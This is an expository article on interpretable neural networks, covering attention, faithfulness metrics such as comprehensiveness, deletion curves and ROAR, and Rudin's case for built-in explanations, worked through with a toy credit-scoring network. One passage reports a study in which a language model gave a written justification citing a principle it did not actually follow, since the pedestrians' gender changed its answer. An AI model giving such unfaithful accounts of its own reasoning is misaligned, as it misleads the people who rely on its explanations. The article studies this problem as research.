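# Neural Networks Built to Show Which Inputs Mattered: Attention, Sparsity and Gating

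## What it means for a network to show which inputs mattered

A neural network turns a list of numbers into a prediction through a long series of multiplications and additions. An algorithm finds the multipliers from past examples. Lenders and insurers use such models to judge risk, and a person who is refused may want to know which facts in the application led to the refusal. In most networks, reading the arithmetic doesn't answer this, because no single number in it corresponds to a single fact.

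Some researchers have responded by designing networks in which one part of the computation is meant to show which inputs mattered, such as the share of weight that a layer gives to each word, or a switch that shuts an input out. These networks are called "inherently interpretable", "ante-hoc" or "explainable-by-design", among other names, and Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat these terms as synonyms in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*. Researchers disagree about whether the designs work as intended, and a very small model is the easiest way to follow the disagreement.

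### From a credit score to a network

Take a lender that scores applicants on three input features: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of missed payments. An input feature is one piece of what a model receives about a case. In other settings it might be a word, a pixel or a lab value. The simplest model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

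score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt − 8 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two missed payments scores 50 + 20 − 10 − 16 = 44. A lender with a cut-off of 50 would refuse the applicant, and the sum shows why. Missed payments subtracted 16 points and debt subtracted 10, while income added only 20. This is a linear model, and Ji and colleagues count linear regression among the most interpretable techniques because each coefficient gives the sensitivity of the output to one input. The explanation still depends on the choice of baseline. The 20 points for income compare this applicant with someone who earns nothing. Compared with an average applicant who earns 60, the same income lowers the score by 10 points.

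The weights come from training. The lender collects past loans whose outcomes it knows, and an algorithm computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from those outcomes. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The loss doesn't reward weights for being understandable to a person, though this hardly matters when there are only three.

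It starts to matter with one more layer. Put two hidden units between the inputs and the score. Each computes its own weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero:

unit A = max(0, income − 2 × debt)

unit B = max(0, debt + 10 × missed payments − 25)

score = 40 + A − 2 × B

For the same applicant, A is 20, B is 5 and the score is 50. The values 20 and 5 are activations, and together they form the network's internal representation of this applicant. A large network has dozens of layers, each with thousands of activations.

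The number of points lost to debt depends on the other two inputs, so no single line of the calculation shows it. Debt enters both units. In unit A it subtracts 20, but if income were zero, A would be zero whatever the debt. In unit B, a debt of 10 has an effect only because the missed payments have already brought the sum close to 25.

The weights do not show which inputs mattered either. For an applicant with the same debt and missed payments but an income of 15, unit A is zero, and another thousand dollars of income would change nothing, although the weight on income is the same as before. Conversely, Ji and colleagues point out that an input with a tiny weight can still change the output a great deal when several nonlinear layers lie between them.

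### Measuring a finished network from outside

One common way around this is to use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. For images, a single backward pass through the network gives a gradient for every pixel, and a "saliency map" highlights the pixels with the largest gradients (Chaszczewicz, 2023, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*). In the small credit network, the gradients are +1 per thousand of income, −4 per thousand of debt and −20 per missed payment. These figures depend on the units, so a popular variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives +40, −40 and −40, all equal in size. But a gradient is reliable only for inputs close to the current ones. Here it implies that removing both missed payments would add 40 points, when the true gain is 10, because unit B reaches zero a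 quarter of the way through the change and stays there. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection more generally, arguing that people usually care about the effect of removing a feature or changing it substantially, and that nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to be close enough to linear for the gradient to measure that effect.

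Leave-one-out takes the larger step directly by removing one input, running the network again and recording how far the output moves. With zero standing for "removed", income is worth +20, debt −30 and missed payments −10, so debt now matters most. These figures accurately report three experiments, but they are not shares of the score. They add up to −20, whereas this applicant scores 10 points *more* than someone with zeros throughout. The method also needs a stand-in for the missing input, and the choice affects the result. A debt of zero is ordinary, but a blank in the middle of a sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the new output depends more on how the network extrapolates than on the missing word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues address this by masking inputs at random throughout training, so that the network is trained on inputs with gaps.

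Gradient times value and leave-one-out give identical results on the linear score and differ only once the hidden layer is added. Importance measures also disagree in full-size networks. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe "great disagreement" among measures that are each reputed to be faithful, that is, to match what the network used.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

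Gradients and leave-one-out both produce an attribution, which is a score for how much each input feature contributed to one output. Both are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after the network has been trained without regard to explanation. With a built-in explanation, the attribution comes from quantities that the network itself uses to compute its output. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, offer a practical criterion. The readable components must lie on the computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output.

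Gradients are a slightly awkward case because they come entirely from the network's own weights, but the network never uses them to make a prediction. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call them byproducts of the computation rather than building blocks of the prediction.

The word "attribution" is used for both inputs and training examples. In a loan model, input attribution identifies which facts in the present application moved the score, and attention weights, gates and sparse units bear on this question. A separate line of research looks for the past loans that shaped the network's weights. Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs, offers both kinds of attribution. For inputs, it replaces a word fragment with a trained "absent" marker and measures the change in the output. For training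 data, it retrieves documents whose internal representations resemble that of the output. Its builders call this similarity, not causation. A causal claim would require an estimate of how the network would have turned out without the document.

### The case for building the explanation in

The best-known argument for built-in explanations comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a paper that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, urges developers to stop attaching explanations to opaque models and to use interpretable ones from the start. Reduced to its skeleton, and applied to networks, the argument runs:

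1. A post-hoc explanation is a second account of the model, and it can diverge from the model.
2. A built-in explanation is part of the computation that produces the output.
3. So a built-in explanation is faithful.

Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the original model completely would be the original model, and nobody would need both. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the two agree, they may have used different features to reach the same answer. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal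 history correlate with race, and COMPAS does not appear to be linear, so the fitted model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

"Must be wrong" is too strong for some post-hoc measures. It fits explanations that are themselves substitute models, like ProPublica's. Leave-one-out measures the original model directly, so if removing the debt raises the score by 30 points, that result is true. The mistake is to read the 30 points as the debt's share of the decision.

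A test of saliency maps by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), which Chaszczewicz recounts, gives better evidence of divergence. They randomised the networks' weights, or trained networks on random labels, and compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed. Most of the others produced much the same map whether or not the network had learned anything. Later work has qualified this result a little, because a method can fail on a particular task without being insensitive to the weights in general. Still, a user with one network and one map cannot tell whether the map depends on what the network learned.

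Rudin argues that a built-in explanation is part of the computation, and points to an image classifier that identifies birds. The classifier compares patches of a photograph with stored prototypes, such as the typical head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin calls the prototypes and similarities it displays "the actual computations of the model". Rudin also rejects the view that such models must be less accurate. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, yet interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and one won a prize.

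Researchers still use this argument. Gao and colleagues describe the aim of intrinsic design as an explanation "inseparable from the computation itself". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites Rudin in proposing interpretable architectures as a way around the unreliable reasoning that language models write out, but cautions that an inherently interpretable model does not guarantee faithful reasoning.

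### The missing premise

As that caveat suggests, the conclusion follows only if being part of the computation is enough to show which inputs mattered. The credit network is a counterexample. Its last line is score = 40 + A − 2 × B, where unit A contributes exactly +20 and unit B exactly −10. Both figures are part of the computation, and changing either one changes the score. They correctly describe what the units contribute, but the units are not inputs. Labelling unit A "income" would hide the fact that debt had cut it in half.

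Madsen and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that designers often constrain only one part of a network to be readable and leave the rest opaque. They give attention in earlier text networks as an example. The attention layer takes a weighted average, which anyone can read. But it averages internal representations from a recurrent layer underneath, which can already have mixed the words together or moved information from one position to another. A large weight at a word's position therefore does not necessarily belong to that word.

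A model can show every step of its computation and still not show exactly which inputs mattered. Imagine a decision tree that first splits applicants by income, at 50. The two branches treat debt differently, but both refuse anyone with three or more missed payments. For an applicant with an income of 40 and three missed payments, the path reads "income below 50, three or more missed payments, refuse". The income test was part of the computation, but it made no difference, because a high earner with the same record would also be refused. *No silver bullet*, an article on such models, argues that explanations read off by inspection can be correct and still include any number of superfluous features. It proposes computing the minimal explanation separately, even though these models are promoted as readable.

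Lobet and Chiaromonte write that "intrinsicness alone proves insufficient." They also require that the attributions build the prediction directly, through a simple operation, and that the features being weighted are interpretable. One of their experiments suggests that even this may not be enough to find the relevant inputs. They trained a network on artificial images of shapes. Its output was a sum of pixel values times coefficients, and a deliberately crude component produced the coefficients. The network classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. The early layers had in effect already computed the answer, and the coefficients only passed it on to the sum.

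Madsen, Ismail and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model by five conditions. The attributed parts must belong to the model's computation. The attribution must predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the intervention must be of a kind included in the model's training. Any human-readable labels must be accurate, and the attributed parts must account for a stated fraction of the output. Under this definition, the two hidden units of the credit network are not an adequate account of the inputs, however exact their arithmetic is.

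None of this counts much against Rudin's favourites, short rule lists and point-score cards, which are simple throughout. Rudin does not endorse attention maps, and shows two for one photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Others have stretched the argument to cover networks with a single readable layer. In their review *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) list faithfulness as an advantage of interpretable networks, including attention-based ones. A few pages later they concede that this is an intuition that needs systematic evaluation, and that only one of the works they cover had tested it experimentally.

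In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, written partly in reply to Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise" and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. This seems right, but it is harder than it sounds because the obvious tests, gradients and leave-one-out, can disagree. In a network with three inputs and two hidden units, one test rates missed payments as important as debt, while the other rates them only a third as important.

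## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

An explanation of a network's output is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network used to produce it, and plausible to the extent that a person finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing the two, because an explanation can have either quality without the other and researchers often treat them as the same.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation that was plausible but unfaithful. The researchers gave the language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its written explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders. Under that principle the car should still have gone straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to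 swerve. The pedestrians' gender had changed the output, though nothing in the first answer would have made a reader suspicious.

Conversely, a faithful map can look wrong. Suppose a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass, and comes to rely on the grass. A map that highlights the grass and not the cow would be faithful, but most people would think it was broken. For this reason, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a paper on explaining image classifiers, warns that scoring a map by its overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the object can penalise a faithful map.

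Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model. They also reject better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, for much the same reason that Rudin gives against post-hoc explanations, and they call for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

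### Removing the highlighted words

Most such measures use ablation, which means removing part of the input. Leave-one-out is the simplest case. Two of the best-known measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text classifiers. It consists of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the correct answer. A set of marked or highlighted words is called a rationale.

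Take a film review that a network classifies as positive with probability 0.90, and an explanation that highlights a few of its words. Without those words the probability is 0.55. With only those words it is 0.85. Then:

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35

sufficiency gap = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

High comprehensiveness means the network loses confidence when the highlighted words are removed. A small gap means the highlighted words are nearly enough on their own to maintain its confidence. DeYoung and colleagues call this gap "sufficiency", which is confusing because a lower score is better. Both numbers can be negative if removing words makes the network more confident.

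An attribution gives every word a score, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also repeat the calculation with random scores, because some networks lose confidence no matter which words are removed. On film reviews, random scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, attention weights 0.129, gradients 0.142 and LIME 0.187. LIME is a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input.

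Attention weights agreed best with the human-marked passages on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven. So the explanations that best matched human judgment were not the most faithful by this measure. The measure favors LIME, which works in much the same way, by altering inputs and measuring how the output changes.

A small sufficiency gap may not mean that a rationale is informative. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, studied the gap using human-marked rationales from six datasets and four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters, each trained three times per task. They expected a small gap to indicate an informative rationale and so a text the model would classify correctly, but found the opposite for two of the models. Using versions of the models trained to attend to the rationales,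 they compared the tenth of texts with the largest gaps to the tenth with the smallest. On the task where this training had helped most, accuracy was higher on the large-gap texts by 62 percentage points for BERT and 75 for GPT-Neo, but by only 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that the gap reflects the influence of the surrounding words more than the strength of the rationale, and propose renaming it "contextual impact".

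This result is partly arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues track the probability of the correct label, and the gap can't exceed the probability the model gives that label on the full text, so a text the model gets badly wrong can't have a large gap. But their interpretation of the measure doesn't depend on the correlation. If a network gives a label a probability of 0.55 on both the full text and the rationale, the other words in the text have cancelled out and the gap is zero, even though the rationale is weak.

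### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, researchers usually remove pixels gradually. In a deletion test, they start from the full image, replace the pixels that the saliency map ranks highest, a few at a time, and plot the probability of the predicted class. A good map makes the curve drop quickly, so the area under it is small. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a large area. Deletion roughly measures comprehensiveness at every cut-off, and insertion roughly measures sufficiency.

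A word can simply be deleted, but a pixel has to be replaced with another value. The choice of replacement can decide which map scores best, even for a model as simple as the linear credit score. For the same applicant as before, setting each input to zero moves the score by 20 points for income, 16 for missed payments and 10 for debt. Adding a random amount between zero and one to each input instead moves the score by an average of 4 points for missed payments, 0.5 for debt and 0.25 for income, so income drops from first place to last even though the model is the same.

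*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. Gradient times value gets the best possible deletion score when the test replaces pixels with zeros, and the plain gradient does when the test adds uniform noise. The paper also compares more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and eleven fills. The methods' deletion ranking changed substantially with the fill.

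The insertion ranking was steadier for a bad reason: an insertion test starts with an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of the score accumulates on images far from anything in the training data. A map scores well if it moves the image out of that region in few steps. In a deletion test, 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still fairly normal.

### Inputs that back each other up

Ablation can also fail because inputs interact, regardless of how the removed inputs are filled in. Suppose the output is 1 if x1 or x2 is true, and both are true. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, even though the output depends only on them. If the output is 1 only when both are true, removing either one changes it to 0, so each wrongly gets credit for the whole output.

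Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to the assumption, behind erasure tests, that different inputs contribute independently. Real inputs often contain duplicates, such as a film review that calls the film wonderful four times or a photograph of several dogs. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares two kinds of map on photographs with several copies of one object. A map based on sensitivity highlights every copy because each affects the output, while a map of sufficient pixels doesn't have to highlight them all, since fewer may be enough.

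Both maps are correct, but they measure different things. A lending rule shows how far they can differ. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either both a high income and a steady job or both large savings and a guarantor, and one applicant has all four.

- One explanation is "income and job". Take both away and the lender still approves, because of the savings and the guarantor. Comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible. Keep only these two and the lender approves, so the sufficiency gap is 0, the best possible.
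- Another explanation is "income and savings". Take both away and neither route to approval is complete, so comprehensiveness is 1. Keep only these two and the lender refuses, so the gap is also 1.

Comprehensiveness favours "income and savings" and sufficiency favours "income and job", with no noise, no strange inputs and complete knowledge of the rule.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change, averaged over many altered inputs. In the credit network, the gradient overstated the gain from removing both missed payments by 30 points, so the squared difference for that alteration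 is 30², or 900.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

All these scores share a problem with leave-one-out. An altered input has lost information but may also be unfamiliar to the model, and the scores can't separate the two effects. Two studies in 2026 measured how much the results depend on how pixels are removed.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a network to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, using a public set of 1,022 scans with 116 held back for testing. They compared seven kinds of saliency map and four ways of removing image patches. Two of these filled the patch with black or white, using values well outside the range of the scans. A third filled it with the scan's own darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, removed the patch from the network's internal computation, so it needed no fill.

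With black fill, a random ranking of patches had a deletion area of 0.355 and every real method fell between 0.346 and 0.358, so by that test none of the maps contained much information. With attention masking, the random ranking rose to 0.512, while the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336. Grad-CAM weights a late layer's activations by their gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights across layers. Changing how patches were removed made the same maps score clearly better than chance. There is less evidence for the study's other emphasized claim, that rankings depend on the fill, at least among the top methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swapped places by margins of 0.01 or less, well inside the confidence intervals.

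A less familiar pitfall, which mattered more, is comparing maps that explain a particular class, such as "malignant", with a plain attention map, which is the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues made the comparison fair by averaging the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random and worse than the plain attention map's 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from being given the class to explain. The network classified only 57% of test scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better classifiers.

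Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested an idea close to the case for built-in explanations, that an explanation map will be more faithful if it comes from operations the network itself uses. They used about 173,000 labelled silicon wafer maps in nine classes of defect pattern. They trained four kinds of network three times each and paired each kind with an explanation method that suited its structure. For ViT-Tiny, an attention-based network, they used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers. For the other three, they used Grad-CAM.

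With zero as the fill, attention rollout had a deletion area of 0.211, against 0.432 to 0.525 for the rest, although ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier. Then they blurred the pixels instead of zeroing them, using one trained network of each kind and 198 wafers:

| Network and explanation | Deletion area, zero fill | Deletion area, blur fill |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
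| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout was the clear winner when pixels were set to zero, but nearly last when they were blurred. Jia and colleagues defend zero as the natural choice for wafers, since zero is the code for background and a blurred defect may still be recognisable. That argument is reasonable for this dataset, but it limits the claim that rollout is more faithful to wafers with zeroed pixels.

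They also applied one method, RISE, to all four networks. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the network is confident. All four deletion areas fell to between 0.091 and 0.130, better than any of the tailored explanations. RISE probably benefits from zeroing pixels just as the test does. But on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects, it scored between 0.656 and 0.938, worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where Grad-CAM was used. On the same photographs, attention rollout produced the most plausible maps, which overlapped best with the true defects, but by deletion area it was the least faithful of the tailored explanations.

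Researchers sometimes also check stability, meaning that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. Stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that ignores the input is also very stable. In the wafer study, DenseNet's maps were among the most stable under small rotations and noise, with an average similarity of 0.891, but they had the worst deletion area with zero fill. They highlighted much the same region on most wafers, whatever the defect.

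### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed handling unfamiliar inputs by retraining the network on them. Its test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest in every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the map found the informative pixels, the new network should have low accuracy.

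A comparison on ImageNet shows why retraining a network after removing pixels can be necessary. A standard classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A new network trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was still there, and the original network failed because it had never seen such pictures.

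Under ROAR, three popular kinds of map (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random rankings and often worse. All three had looked effective without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

After retraining, the measured accuracy is that of a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the missing inputs. When accuracy doesn't drop, however, we can conclude little about the original network, as their own artificial test shows. They generated data with 16 features, all containing a shared random disturbance and four also containing a signal that determined the label. They fitted a linear model and removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking,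 which put the four signal features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell as soon as they removed the other features. With retraining, it held until they began removing the signal features, and they took this as proof that ROAR had exposed a bad ranking.

But a linear model fitted to all 16 features also puts weight on the other twelve, because they help it estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the signal. Removing them therefore lowered the fitted model's accuracy, while the retrained model learned to predict the label without them. ROAR correctly identified where the information about the label was, but not which features the original model used.

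Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a map's ROAR score can also improve while the map loses information about the network. For example, suppose the label equals x1 and x2 is irrelevant, but some networks rely on x1 and others on x2. A faithful map marks whichever input the network uses. A map that always marks x1 contains no information about the network, but it scores better because removing x1 always destroys all information about the label.

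Blurring the maps has a similar effect for photographs. Song and colleagues smoothed existing maps without using the network or the image, so the smoothing couldn't add information about the network. On three image datasets, one kind of smoothing improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. For ROAD, a variant designed to reduce ROAR's biases, the counts were 76 and 78. When a map is smooth, the pixels removed form solid blocks, and nearby pixels can't fill in for a missing block as they can for scattered dots. With half of each bird photograph missing, retrained networks were 71% accurate if the missing pixels were chosen individually at random and 28% accurate if they formed one random rectangle. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

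### Comparing with a reference

An easier approach is to compare an attribution with one that seems trustworthy, usually gradients or leave-one-out. The comparison uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the inputs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. This assumes that the trusted attribution is right. In the credit network, ranking the inputs by the size of their gradients puts missed payments first, then debt, then income. Leave-one-out puts debt first, then income, then missed payments. The rank correlation between them is −0.5, so an attribution that matched one ranking exactly would score −0.5 against the other. A low correlation shows that two methods measure different things, but not which one is unfaithful.

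Synthetic tasks supply a better reference, because the researcher writes the rule that generates the labels and so knows which inputs determine them. But the network may have learned a different rule that gives the same answers, as with the twelve extra features in the ROAR test. If two inputs are exact copies, it may use either. Synthetic tasks are most convincing when the label can be predicted only from the true inputs and the network gets nearly every case right. The network must then have used those inputs, so an explanation that omits them is incomplete.

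Mayne and colleagues avoid removal altogether. They count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer to predict what the model will do on related cases. Another language model predicts the answers with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the gain is 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, or 25%. Across 18 language models, the models' own explanations gave gains of 11% to 37% on 7,000 pairs of cases. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The related cases came from real data and differed in at most two features, so they were not unusual inputs for the model. However, the score also depends on how well the observer reads the explanation.

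### How often the measures disagree

Measures of faithfulness often disagree about which explanation method is better, though there is no general rate of disagreement. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports deletion and insertion scores for nine explanation methods on 200 bird photographs. The two scores favour different methods in 15 of the 36 possible pairs. B-cos, a network designed to be interpretable, came second on deletion and last on insertion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), citing earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, says that the top method on one measure is often at the bottom on another. It recommends that researchers report several measures and where they disagree.

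Careful researchers now also include a random ranking as a control and report exactly how they removed inputs. They either try more than one removal method or use a network trained with masked inputs, so that inputs with parts removed resemble its training data. They compare explanations on the same network and for the same class. DeYoung and colleagues skipped the faithfulness measures for networks that pass only selected words to the predicting part, because they considered such selections faithful by construction. Few researchers would accept this today without a check such as EVAL-X, which tests whether the choice of words itself reveals the answer.

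Averaging these scores into one number would hide the disagreement between them, some of which comes from differences in what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues argue that whoever picks a measure has to justify it by the setting. An auditor who suspects that a lender's network uses race wants to see every input that could have affected the result, and a sufficient explanation that leaves race out doesn't show that race had no effect. For a doctor who wants to know whether a scan contains enough evidence for a diagnosis, a sufficient explanation may work well, even if other parts of the scan would have led the network to the same answer.

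## What an attention weight is

An attention layer averages a list of vectors, one for each word of a text or patch of an image, using weights that the network recomputes for each input. Each weight is a share between 0 and 1, so the weights are easy to print as a heat map over the text. A weight does not always show how important its vector is, and the arithmetic of a single layer shows why. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) gives the usual interpretation, that each weight is "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is".

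### One layer, step by step

Suppose a network has to judge whether the three-word review "Slow, superb film" is positive. Each word has already become a vector, its internal representation. The layer multiplies each word's vector by one trained matrix to get a key, kⱼ, and by another to get a value, vⱼ, where j is the word's position. It also needs a query, q, a vector that determines which keys get a high score. In a classifier, the query may be a trained vector that is the same for every text. The layer then does three things:

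1. It scores each word by multiplying the query and the key number by number and adding up the results: sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the key.
2. It turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
3. It averages the values: c = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃.

If the scores are 1.95 for "film", 0.69 for "superb" and 0 for "slow", their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, though some variants do.

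These formulas come from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which writes all three steps as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V. The paper divides by √d because the products tend to grow with the length of the vectors. Without the division, softmax could give nearly all the weight to one position, making its gradients too small for training to progress.

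### Weight and contribution

The layer uses the keys to compute the attention weights, then uses those weights to average the values. Suppose the network's last step is a weighted sum, score = w · c + b, where c is that average, w is a trained vector and b is a constant. Each word then contributes its attention weight times w · vⱼ, where vⱼ is the word's value. The term w · vⱼ is the amount the word would add to the score if it had all the attention.

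| Word | Attention weight | Push at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| superb | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| slow | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

"Film" gets 70% of the attention but contributes the least. The weights are also never negative, so the figures 0.2 and 0.1 don't show that "superb" raises the score while "slow" lowers it.

Contributions are also limited, because they treat the weights as fixed. If we delete "film" before the softmax step, the weights of the other two words rise to 0.67 and 0.33, and the total contribution rises by 0.63, from 0.37 to 1.00. Deleting "superb" changes the total by only 0.41. So "film" has the smallest contribution but the largest leave-one-out effect, because deleting it gives the other words more weight.

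### RETAIN

We can calculate each input's contribution to a weighted average only if the averaged vectors don't already mix several inputs. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed a network for patient records to meet this condition. A record is a sequence of visits, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Standard attention models of the time averaged the states of a recurrent network, which already mix several inputs. Choi and colleagues instead used recurrent networks only to compute the weights, and kept the averaged vectors simple.

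For visit j, the input xⱼ has a 1 for every code recorded at that visit and a 0 for every other code. Multiplying it by a trained matrix E gives the visit's vector, vⱼ = E xⱼ, which is just the sum of the columns of E that belong to the recorded codes. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from latest to earliest. One produces a single attention weight αⱼ for each visit, using softmax. The other produces βⱼ, a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that rescales each coordinate of vⱼ. With ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the score for heart failure is:

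score = w · (α₁β₁ ⊙ v₁ + … + αₙβₙ ⊙ vₙ) + b

A final function converts this score into a probability. Because each vⱼ is a sum over codes, the score splits into one term for each code in each visit:

contribution of code k in visit j = αⱼ × [w · (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ)] × xⱼₖ

Here eₖ is the column of E for code k. The contributions can be negative, and together with b they add up exactly to the score.

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, an American health system, using 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 controls. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with heart failure above a randomly chosen control. RETAIN scored 0.8705, an ordinary recurrent network 0.8706 and logistic regression on counts of codes 0.7900. In 2016 this was good evidence that a network with a readable final step could be as accurate as an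 ordinary recurrent network.

The formula holds α and β fixed, although the recurrent networks compute both from the same codes. In one of the paper's examples, Choi and colleagues added two heart drugs to a patient's record, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, as one would hope, but adding them also reduced the positive contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit. The formula attributes that part of the drugs' effect to the diseases. The paper's case that the contributions are meaningful rests on this one patient, whose old skin complaints contributed little and whose recent heart problems contributed a lot. This pattern makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't test faithfulness.

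### Many heads and layers

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Every position has its own query, so each head produces a square table of weights with one row per position. BERT-base, a widely studied language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables for a single text.

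Each layer also adds the result of attention to the vector already at that position (a residual connection), rescales the sum and passes it through a small feed-forward network. After one layer, the vector at "film" may contain much information about "superb", so weights in later layers have the same problem as weights over a recurrent network's states. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and gave example heat maps, but these show weights on positions, not on the original words.

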